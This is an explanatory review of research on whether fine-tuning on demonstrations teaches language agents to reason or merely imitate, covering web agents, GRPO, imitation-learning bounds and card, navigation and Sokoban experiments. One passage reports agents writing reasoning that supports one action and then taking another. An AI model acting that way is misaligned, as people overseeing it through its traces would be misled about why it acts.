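# Does fine-tuning on demonstrations teach language agents to reason or to imitate?

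## How agents learn from demonstrations, and what would count as reasoning

A language agent is a language model that reads an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a program, takes an action, such as a click or a tool call, and repeats this until the task ends. A web agent does this through a browser. Developers often train language agents on demonstrations, which are records of a person or a stronger model carrying out a task, usually successfully. The training makes the model more likely to produce what the records contain. Researchers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or behaviour cloning when the records are whole runs of a task.

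Researchers disagree about what agents learn from demonstrations. Agents might learn a transferable procedure, meaning a way of solving tasks that still works when names, layout, rules or difficulty change. Or they might learn surface imitation, reproducing regularities of the demonstrations (a name, a position, a stock phrase, an order of steps) and failing when these change but the task does not. Much of the clearest evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and tool-use sandboxes rather than from browsers, so it matters what kind of agent each result is about.

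### One step of a web agent

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes BrowserGym, widely used research software that lets a model operate an ordinary browser. At each step it gives the agent the goal, a list of open tabs, the content of the current page and, if the last action failed, the error message. The page content can be a screenshot, the raw page structure or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements with their roles, labels and identifiers. In *Region4Web* (2026), each line of the tree holds an identifier, a role, a name and a value, with indentation to show nesting. A shop's search box might appear as `[12] searchbox "Search products"`. BrowserGym injects the identifiers into the page so that an action can refer to exactly one element. To press an upvote button on one example page, the agent issues `click("169")`.

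Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, give a compact notation for this. At step $t$ the agent receives the goal $g$, the history so far $h_t$ and the page $s_t$, written out as an accessibility tree. It produces a reasoning trace $c_t$, which is the text a model writes before acting (also called chain of thought), and then an action $a_t$. With $x_t = (g, h_t, s_t)$ for everything that goes in, the agent with weights $\theta$ is a probability distribution

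$$\pi_\theta(c_t, a_t \mid x_t) = \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t, c_t).$$

If the goal is to find an electric kettle, the trace might be "The page has a search box, and searching is quicker than browsing," and the action would be `fill("12", "electric kettle")`. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its goal, observations, traces and actions.

These inputs are long. In AgentTrek, a dataset of web demonstrations, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues found trajectories of up to 45 steps and single pages of up to 180,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Agents therefore rarely see their whole past. In *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark that presents the same websites in six designs, Ishmam and Marino (2026) keep only the latest page and the agent's earlier responses. Their agents write a plan, a memory note, a trace and an action at each step, and a checker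 scores the attempt 1 or 0 at the end.

### Training on demonstrations

Typically, a large teacher model attempts many tasks, and a smaller student model trains on the successful attempts. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. Ishmam and Marino used GPT-5 as the teacher and gave it plans that people had refined. GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts.

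The student then minimises a loss over these trajectories. If the training covers actions alone, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher and $\tau$ a trajectory. An action to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.99 adds 0.01. The loss counts only what the agent should write. The page and the instructions are inputs, and the student gets no credit for predicting them.

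If the training covers traces as well, the loss gains a term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t, c_t)\Big].$$

A trace may run to a hundred tokens and an action to ten, so most of the tokens in this sum belong to the trace. The action term also changes, because the student now predicts the action conditioned on the teacher's trace. But the formula doesn't require the student to use that trace. If the page and the history are enough to predict the action, the action term can fall to almost nothing while the student ignores $c_t$.

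Training on the extra text can still help. Ishmam and Marino trained the small model Qwen-3 4B on different parts of the teacher's responses and tested it on one design of their sites. Its success rate was 23.3% when trained on actions alone, 25.9% on actions with traces, and 38.5% on actions with traces, plans and memory notes. This result comes from web agents, but it doesn't establish whether the text guided the actions or only improved training.

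Both losses average over pages that the teacher visited. A student that clicks the wrong link may land on a page that no successful demonstration contains, and it has not been trained on what to do there. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* describes SFT as off-policy because the data come from another model. On-policy data come from the model being trained.

### Training on the agent's own attempts

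Reinforcement learning (RL) uses on-policy data. The agent makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The objective is the expected total reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The trajectories now come from $\pi_\theta$, the agent itself, where SFT drew them from $\pi_E$.

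Many of the RL results on language agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage that measures how it did against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight rollouts of the kettle task succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success then gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rewards of 1 and −1, which *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* uses, give the same two numbers. The convention for the standard deviation matters a little, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum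 of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives about +1.62 and −0.54.

If all eight rollouts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to lopsided groups. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, while four successes among eight get +1 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that some researchers remove by dropping the division, though this gives less weight to rare successes on hard problems.

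The advantages then enter the full GRPO objective, to which the $k$-th token of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

Training maximises the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the $G$ rollouts in the group.

Here $\rho_{i,k}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout, and $\bar\rho_{i,k}$ is the same ratio clipped to lie between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, and *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* omits this term because it did not help in early experiments.

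In this basic form, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the search box correctly but makes a mistake at the checkout, the tokens for both steps get −0.58. Training reinforces the correct search overall only across many rollouts, some of which search well and go on to succeed.

SFT and RL therefore differ both in who produced the data and in whether the model learns from failed runs. Rejection fine-tuning is an intermediate case, in which the model generates its own rollouts and trains only on the successful ones, using the ordinary SFT loss. Comparing SFT on a teacher's runs with GRPO changes both factors at once, so that comparison alone can't show which one mattered.

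### A toy shop

Imagine a small online shop from which a developer records a thousand demonstrations. On every page, the top of the accessibility tree looks like this:

```
[11] link "Home"
[12] searchbox "Search products"
[13] button "Search"
```

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. One policy might memorise that it should type into element 12 to search. Another might look for an element whose role and label suit a search, then use the identifier on that line. On every training page, both issue `fill("12", "electric kettle")`. If both give that action a probability of 0.99, they have the same training loss. They also perform equally well on new pages of the same shop and on products that no demonstration mentions.

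Then the shop adds a link for gift cards:

```
[11] link "Home"
[12] link "Gift cards"
[13] searchbox "Search products"
[14] button "Search"
```

The two policies behave differently only on the changed page. There, the policy with the memorised number tries to type into a link and gets an error, while the policy that searches by function types into element 13 and continues.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut predicts better in training, as with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In the shop, neither policy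 predicts better in training, so something incidental decides which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found that they behaved differently under stress tests in image recognition, medical prediction and language processing. None of these systems were agents, but for agents too, a single training run may provide little evidence about the method behind it.

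Switching to RL doesn't settle whether an agent learns to reason or to imitate. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) make this point in *One Task, Many Interfaces* about agents that call software tools. An agent that reads the tools' descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same reward as one that relies on a familiar name or a position in the list. So the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" may be a fair summary of experiments, but it does not follow from the two training objectives.

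Nor do more recordings of the same pages help. Ishmam and Marino prove a bound on how far an agent's expected loss on a fresh version of a website can exceed its training loss. The bound has two parts,

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} \quad\text{and}\quad B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of versions in the training data, $M$ the number of examples from each, $B$ the largest possible loss on one example, $|\Theta|$ the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $M$ does not appear in the second part, so extra examples from one version leave it where it was. For a real network $B$ and $|\Theta|$ are enormous, and the proof treats versions as random draws, so the bound is a guide to direction and not a forecast. The shop shows the same thing more simply. Another thousand recordings with the search box at 12 change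 nothing, and one recording with the box at 13 gives the two policies different losses.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) stores recorded actions by role and label because the identifiers that a site's code generates can change whenever developers rebuild it. Memorising those identifiers would usually fail during training if the pages were varied, so an agent is more likely to rely on names that stay the same. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by changing the names of the available actions but not their descriptions. The score of AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on trajectories, fell from 61.2 to 4.44 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.08 when they were meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have that fine-tuning, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. The contrast is not entirely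 clean, because GPT-5-mini coped with the synonyms but dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 with the symbols. Still, AgentLM-14b's fall of over 50 points on synonyms is hard to explain if it was choosing actions by their descriptions.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" refers to at least three separate properties, so two people can disagree about whether an agent reasons and both be right.

One is robustness, which means that the agent's behaviour survives changes that are irrelevant to the task. Tajdini and colleagues count a change to an interface as harmless if the agent can still do the task with the same tool as before, even if the tool's name, its place in the list or the other tools on offer have changed. Gu and colleagues measure robustness as the drop in score, $\Delta = \text{Score}(\mathcal{E}) - \text{Score}(\mathcal{E}')$, between an environment and its rewritten copy. It can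 be hard to decide which changes are irrelevant. In one modern design of the *TIMEWARP* news site, the search box sits behind an icon that the agent has to click before it can type. That adds a step, and a policy that scans the tree for a search box may find none. A change is a fair candidate for an irrelevant one if it doesn't trouble people. Ishmam and Marino tested their designs on people, who succeeded on 97.1% of the goals in every version (though they retried only the failed and harder goals across all six). The scores of some untrained agents that worked from marked-up screenshots varied by as much as 18.8 points over the same versions.

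"Reasoning" can also mean trace-dependence, where an agent's action depends on the trace it wrote beforehand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, test this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and function calling, but not on websites. They compare the "CoT action", which the model gives after writing a trace, with the "prompt action", which it gives when they start its response at the action, without a trace. If the two are equally good, the trace added nothing beyond the prompt. In a harsher test, they replace the trace with one that supports a different action and see whether the model follows the new trace or sticks to what the prompt implied. People can oversee an agent by reading its traces only if its actions depend on them, whatever its success rate.

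The remaining sense of reasoning is reuse, in which the agent applies a procedure from the demonstrations to harder or new tasks. In the shop, that could mean going from "find an electric kettle" to "find the cheapest kettle with at least four stars and put two in the basket". *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* accordingly reports results on new goals within familiar tasks separately from results on tasks left out of training. Success on simple tasks is a poor guide to this kind of reuse. When Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 steps of their AgentTrek training set, it completed 33.3% of the simpler tasks on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, and 2.1% of the tasks that combine several simple ones. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 35.2% and 1.7%, so the demonstrations hardly changed either figure.

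An agent can have any of these properties without the others. The policy that finds the search box by its function is robust to the gift-card link, but if it trained on actions alone, it writes no trace that its actions could depend on, and it may be unable to compare prices. Another agent might write "the search box is element 12, so I will type there" and then do exactly that. Changing the number in the trace would change the action, so the agent is fully trace-dependent, but it still fails when the shop adds the link. A third might handle the cheapest-kettle task by combining memorised identifiers in a new order, which is reuse without robustness. Tajdini and colleagues allow for this case, noting that a policy built on a shortcut can succeed at new tasks as long as the interface stays the same.

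Experiments on web agents also show that an agent can have one of these properties without another. When Ishmam and Marino first fine-tuned agents on demonstrations from a different set of websites, the agents did worse on the researchers' own sites, whereas training on several designs of the same sites improved performance on a design the agents had never seen. They also found that some agents, both trained and untrained, wrote reasoning that supported one action and then took another. If the action happens to be right, the agent finishes the task and the mismatch doesn't affect its score.

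## The view that demonstrations teach imitation

On this view, SFT makes a model better at the version of a task shown in its demonstrations and worse at versions with different rules, and further training widens the gap. Proponents accept that SFT raises benchmark scores, but argue that it does so by fitting the model to the names, formats and habits of the recorded runs. They also argue that RL does more to make a model act on the instructions in its prompt.

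The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues studied a card game and a navigation task, neither of which involves a browser. A comparison of agents that search Wikipedia is closer to web agents, and an older theoretical argument suggests that copying an expert gets riskier as tasks get longer.

### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads both text and images. In GeneralPoints, a card game they designed, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them, so the model has to calculate with card values that never came up in training. For example, with a king, a six and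 two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 works under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum gives 27, and a correct answer is (13 − 6) × 4 − 4. The prompt states the current rule in both training and testing.

The other task uses V-IRL, an environment built on real street views. The model follows written directions through a city and chooses an action at each point on the route. In training, it turns by compass direction, as in `turn_direction(north)`. In the test, it must choose left, right, slightly left or slightly right. A typical instruction is "Turn right to face north", which contains the words for both rules, so to follow the new rule the model often has to do little more than pick a different word from the same sentence.

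Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT, then trained two copies of it further with equal amounts of computation. One copy received more SFT on expert answers, and the other received RL with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. In the RL runs, an automatic checker marked each answer, and the model could try again up to five times on the card task and twice on the navigation task. Its earlier answers and the checker's messages stayed in its context. A correct equation earned 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong total lost 1, and most malformed answers lost 3.

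They also tested changes in appearance while keeping the rules the same. The model trained on black suits and then played with red ones, or trained on routes in New York and then navigated in other cities. The scores below are percentages on the changed versions.

| Changed version | Shared start | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
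| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. The most striking result is navigation in text, where SFT took the model from 80.8% to 1.3%. Chu and colleagues print an example of how such a model fails. The instruction is "Turn right to face northwest", the prompt lists the four relative directions as the only legal turns, and the model answers `turn_direction(northwest)`. It picked out the right sentence and then replied in the vocabulary of its training. (This example comes from an RL run that began from a badly overfitted checkpoint, but they report that the same error becomes more frequent as SFT continues.)

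The figures for the new direction words measure accuracy on single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, 91.8% per step would mean finishing about 42% of ten-step routes, against 12% at the starting 80.8%. With images, neither method got more than 1% of whole routes right under the new words. A model that merely used the wrong words for turns might still score as low as 1.3%, even though moving forward and stopping have the same names under both rules. The routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn, and an attempt ends when the model runs out of tries, so a model that failed every first turn would rarely reach the steps whose names stayed the same.

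The new-cities result comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes. The percentages are consistent with 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. RL's gain is large even with so few routes, but SFT's loss is only one route.

On the image version of the card game, SFT also did poorly on the rule used in training. Chu and colleagues tried ten more runs with different learning rates and different parts of the network frozen, and none scored above about 30%. They found that the model got worse at recognising the cards as SFT went on, and better as RL went on. They guess that SFT fits the many reasoning tokens and underfits the few that name the cards. If so, the low scores on this version are partly due to the model learning the original task poorly, rather than too rigidly.

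Chu and colleagues do find SFT useful as preparation for RL. When they applied RL directly to the untuned Llama model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not reward, including, in one case, a Python program to search for the equation. A little SFT fixed the format, and RL could then train the model on the task. They note that DeepSeek's researchers got RL to work without SFT, and attribute the difference to the starting model.

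### How far the card and navigation results go

"SFT memorizes" overstates these results. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. A model that answers "northwest" instead of "right" is still following an old rule, but it need not have memorised any route. This still counts as surface imitation, because the model's success depended on the vocabulary used in training.

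The shared starting point also complicates the slogan, because it had already been through SFT and still scored 80.8% with the unfamiliar direction words. So the damage came from continuing SFT, and a model trained on some demonstrations could still follow a new rule. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) later reported that accuracy on changed versions of the task peaks at an early SFT checkpoint and then declines, even as the loss on the original version keeps falling. RL then restores much of the lost accuracy but generally doesn't raise it above that early peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reported the same rise and fall, with the peak about a fifth of the way through SFT in one example. These findings support the claim that long SFT makes a model rigid, but they give less support to the idea that RL teaches a general procedure that SFT could not.

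RL could not always undo the damage, either. It failed in one run that Chu and colleagues started from a navigation checkpoint so overfitted that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule.

On the card task, RL gained only 3.5 points in text and 3 with images, and the gain depended on retries. In a separate set of runs with equal computation, RL with ten tries improved performance on the changed version by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 for RL with a single try. The SFT data had no retries, only a prompt and a correct answer. To test whether this mattered, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's replies. Performance under the new rule still declined, and they concluded that the problem lies in SFT itself, not its data. One variation is limited evidence for that conclusion, because the new records still showed only one rule.

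Each task also had one fixed prompt throughout training. A model that sees "J, Q and K count as 10" in the same place thousands of times can match the demonstrations without using the rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) re-ran the card game with varied prompts and, in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to the fixed prompts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the demonstrations contained no long reasoning traces, so the experiment can't show what SFT on such traces would do.

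The card test may also be flawed. The sample test prompts in the appendix give the new values in the task description, but the output format section still has face cards counting as 10. This may be an error in the figures. If the real prompts contained it, both models received contradictory instructions. The comparison between them would still hold, but the low scores would be harder to interpret.

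A similar pattern has since appeared in agents that call software tools. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that SFT-trained agents called the wrong tools when the tools' names changed, and more often the longer they had trained. RL-trained agents also got worse with training, but less so. The paper's explanation is that SFT ties a context to a name, whereas penalties for wrong calls push the agent towards the tools' descriptions. This fits the drop in performance that Gu and colleagues measured on WebShop when they renamed the actions. The behaviour is now well supported, but the explanation is still a hypothesis, because penalties for wrong calls favour reading the descriptions only if the names are sometimes misleading.

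### From two questions to sixteen

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested a change in task length. Their agent answers several questions in one task by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. After each search, it rewrites a short note of what it knows and the software deletes the older material, so the note has to contain everything the agent will need later. This is closer to web work than a card game is, though the agent receives passages of text, not pages to click through.

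They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RL on two-question tasks and, for comparison, another with SFT on GPT-4o runs that used the same note-keeping scheme. The SFT copy was trained on a wider range of tasks, with one, two or three questions. The scores are the average number of exactly correct answers per task, and the last two columns show that average divided by the number of questions.

| Questions per task | RL | SFT | RL, share correct | SFT, share correct |
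|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.300 | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.433 | 35% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.648 | 33% | 22% |
| 4 | 1.120 | 0.626 | 28% | 16% |
| 6 | 1.630 | 0.088 | 27% | 1% |
| 8 | 1.870 | 0.027 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 1.900 | 0.000 | 12% | 0% |

The SFT agent handled four questions, one more than it had trained on, but its performance collapsed beyond that. The RL agent kept answering at sixteen questions, eight times its training length, but it got fewer than two right, barely more than it got with eight questions. So the RL agent carried a procedure over to longer tasks, but the procedure had limits.

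Format may explain part of the collapse. A task scores zero if the agent's tags don't match or if it gives the wrong number of answers, however good its searches were. An agent that never gave more than three answers would therefore fail every longer task. The score of 0.626 at four questions rules out a limit that strict, but a weaker tendency to give too few answers could still account for much of the fall. Zhou and colleagues also allowed 6 turns for tasks with up to four questions and 20 for longer ones, and each search result came with a reminder of the turns left. Both agents therefore met a new turn limit at the point where the SFT agent failed, though the RL agent kept working.

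The two agents used the same base model and note-keeping scheme, but Zhou and colleagues don't report matching the number of runs each agent learned from. This could matter a good deal, because Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalises as well as RL when both have the same total rollout budget.

Results for other agents in the same paper suggest that RL was not enough by itself. Search-R1 and DeepResearcher, two search agents that other groups trained with RL on single questions, scored 0.009 and 0.071 on the sixteen-question tasks. Both keep their whole history in view, so the note-keeping may explain part of the RL agent's result. However, the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with the same note-keeping prompt and no training on these tasks, scored 0.97 at eight questions and 0.396 at sixteen. The SFT agent started from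 a different model, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. Still, a model of the same size could do some of the longer tasks without any demonstrations, and the agent trained on GPT-4o's runs could not. This is probably the most worrying part of the result for anyone who trains agents on demonstrations.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The theoretical argument predates language agents and applies even when the task stays the same. Once a mistake takes a cloned agent to a page that no demonstration covers, the agent is more likely to make another, which takes it somewhere even less familiar. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how severely these mistakes can compound.

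Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with a cost of 1 for a mistake. Let $\epsilon$ be the average rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher on the teacher's own pages. Writing $C(\pi)$ for the total expected cost of a policy, and $\pi_E$ for the teacher as before, the theorem is

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

In a 20-step purchase, a student that disagrees with an error-free teacher 1% of the time would make $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ mistakes per run if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound allows $20^2 \times 0.01 = 4$, twenty times as many.

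In the worst case, an average error rate of 1% over 20 steps could mean that the student errs on the first step in 20% of runs and agrees with the teacher everywhere else. If an error on the first step makes all 20 steps wrong, the expected number of mistakes is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If the student instead has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, the expected number is about 2. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the expected number of mistakes in the worst case, but only doubles it when mistakes stay isolated.

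How much of this applies to a website depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. A wrong link on a shop's home page may cost one click of the back button, whereas an order for the wrong kettle may be final. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a gentler bound,

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon,$$

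where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can get back on track in a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But $\epsilon$ now has to be the error rate on the pages that the student itself reaches, and plain cloning doesn't control that rate, which is why they propose training on the student's own states. A back button helps little if the student never saw anyone use it.

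Most web benchmarks score each run 1 or 0, so a run can't lose more than one point however many mistakes follow the first. In the example, the student departs from the teacher in at most 20% of runs, so its success rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points. That is still a serious loss, but it grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$.

### The reply from learning theory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning is safer than the older analysis suggests. For a deterministic teacher, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that

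$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a reward of 1 for success and $\delta = 0.05$, the student's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the teacher's, whether the task takes 5 steps or 500. Like the bound for website versions, this figure does not predict how a real network will perform, but the formula shows that long tasks need not be harder to clone.

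The proof uses the share of runs that contain any disagreement, while the older theorem uses the average error per step. With an average error of 1% over 20 steps, this share could be as low as 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few runs, or as high as 20%, if no run has more than one. The student and teacher visit the same pages until they first disagree. The chance that the student leaves the teacher's path in its own runs therefore equals the chance of a disagreement in the teacher's runs, which the demonstrations provide evidence about. Ordinary SFT's logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole runs, and Foster and colleagues show that this keeps the share small as $n$ grows. A run that leaves the path can lose at most $R$, which gives the bound.

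If every step carries its own reward, $R$ grows with $T$ and so does the possible loss, but only linearly. The result also depends on several conditions, which web agents meet to different degrees:

- The student must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. An 8-billion-parameter student of a 70-billion-parameter teacher may not be able to, nor may a student that sees less of the page or the history than its teacher did. Depending on how one measures the mismatch, the penalty for long tasks can then return.
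- The student must use the same parameters at every step. Language models do.
- The teacher must be deterministic for the bound above. Language models usually sample their outputs, and with a random teacher the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. Cutting it to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, where a deterministic teacher would need ten times as many. With a single reward for success, the length of the task still doesn't matter. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations can again grow as $T^2$.

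Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which student and teacher had the same architecture. They varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps and found that the student's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. It grew slightly in a simple driving game. It clearly grew with length in the one language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since a longer string of brackets requires a more complex policy, whereas a robot can walk for longer using the same one.

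Long web tasks are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a purchase that takes 40 steps usually involves more conditions to satisfy and more to remember than one that takes 10. Foster and colleagues themselves expect that instability in cloned policies arises in practice, and that current theory's assumptions are too coarse to capture it.

The reply weakens the claim that cloning must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't apply to the experiments above. Its guarantee covers new runs in the environment where the teacher gave its demonstrations, which in the toy shop means the pages as they were before the gift-card link appeared. Chu and colleagues changed the rules after training, and Zhou and colleagues asked for more answers than any demonstration contained.

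## The view that well-chosen demonstrations teach procedures

Researchers who defend SFT accept that it often produces rigid models, but they blame the demonstrations and the training schedule. They argue that ordinary SFT can teach a procedure if the instructions vary, the demonstrations show correct reasoning, training lasts long enough and the model is capable enough to learn from what it copies.

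Lin and colleagues use puzzles to argue the point about instructions and reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* uses maths, science and programming questions to add the conditions about training time and model capability. Neither study involves a browser.

### Right moves under the wrong names

Lin and colleagues used GeneralPoints, the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. The model reads the grid as text and chooses one move at a time, for up to 30 moves, which makes it a very simple language agent. They trained it on 6 × 6 grids with a single box, using 3,981 positions as demonstrations. Each position came with a correct move from a search algorithm but no reasoning.

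Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts that always named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. In the tests, they gave the moves new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, or a mixture of symbols in which `*` meant up and `M` meant right. The puzzles did not change. They first reproduced the collapse that Chu and colleagues had found. Both models solved more than 90% of puzzles with the familiar names, but with the new names, success usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

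A score of zero could mean that the model can no longer play, or that it plays well but gives its moves the wrong names. To separate skill from instruction-following, Lin and colleagues measured validity, the share of responses that use one of the allowed names, whether or not the move is good. In the card game, a valid response must apply the stated card values and form a legal equation. Validity started high and fell quickly during training, so the models could follow the new instructions at first but later stopped doing so.

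To test whether the models still had the skill, they built what they call a fake environment, where the prompt gives new names for the moves but the program accepts only the old ones, so a model can solve the puzzles only by ignoring the new names. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, close to their scores of 98% and 92% on the ordinary version. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were ignoring the part of the prompt that named the moves. An agent in the toy shop makes the same mistake if it types into element 12 regardless of what the page shows.

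The card game supports this explanation for Llama but not for Qwen. When the prompt gave new card values but the scoring used the old ones, Llama got 68%, against 71% on the ordinary game. Qwen got 1%, so it was not simply playing by the old values, but it got only 23% when the face cards were scored as 5. The explanation fits three of the four combinations of model and task.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

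If the models ignored the instructions because the instructions never changed, varying them during training should help. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues named the moves with four random words and defined the words in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as 8 for all of them, or 7, 8 and 9. The training loss stayed the same. In the toy shop, this corresponds to adding recordings with the search box at 13.

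They also tried demonstrations with reasoning traces. To get these, they used RL to train another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task, had it write 16 responses to every problem, and kept the correct ones.

The tables give success rates in percent, with Qwen before the slash and Llama after it. "Answers only" is the original training, and "fake" is the test scored by the old names or values.

| Sokoban training | Familiar version | Moves named by numbers | Moves named by mixed symbols | 10 × 10 grid | Two boxes | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes | Fake |
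|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 64 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 19 / 8 | 93 / 90 |
| Varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 53 / 47 | 33 / 18 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| Traces | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 53 / 60 | 57 / 58 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 32 |
| Varied prompts and traces | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 74 / 67 | 58 / 58 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 34 / 18 | 36 / 5 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

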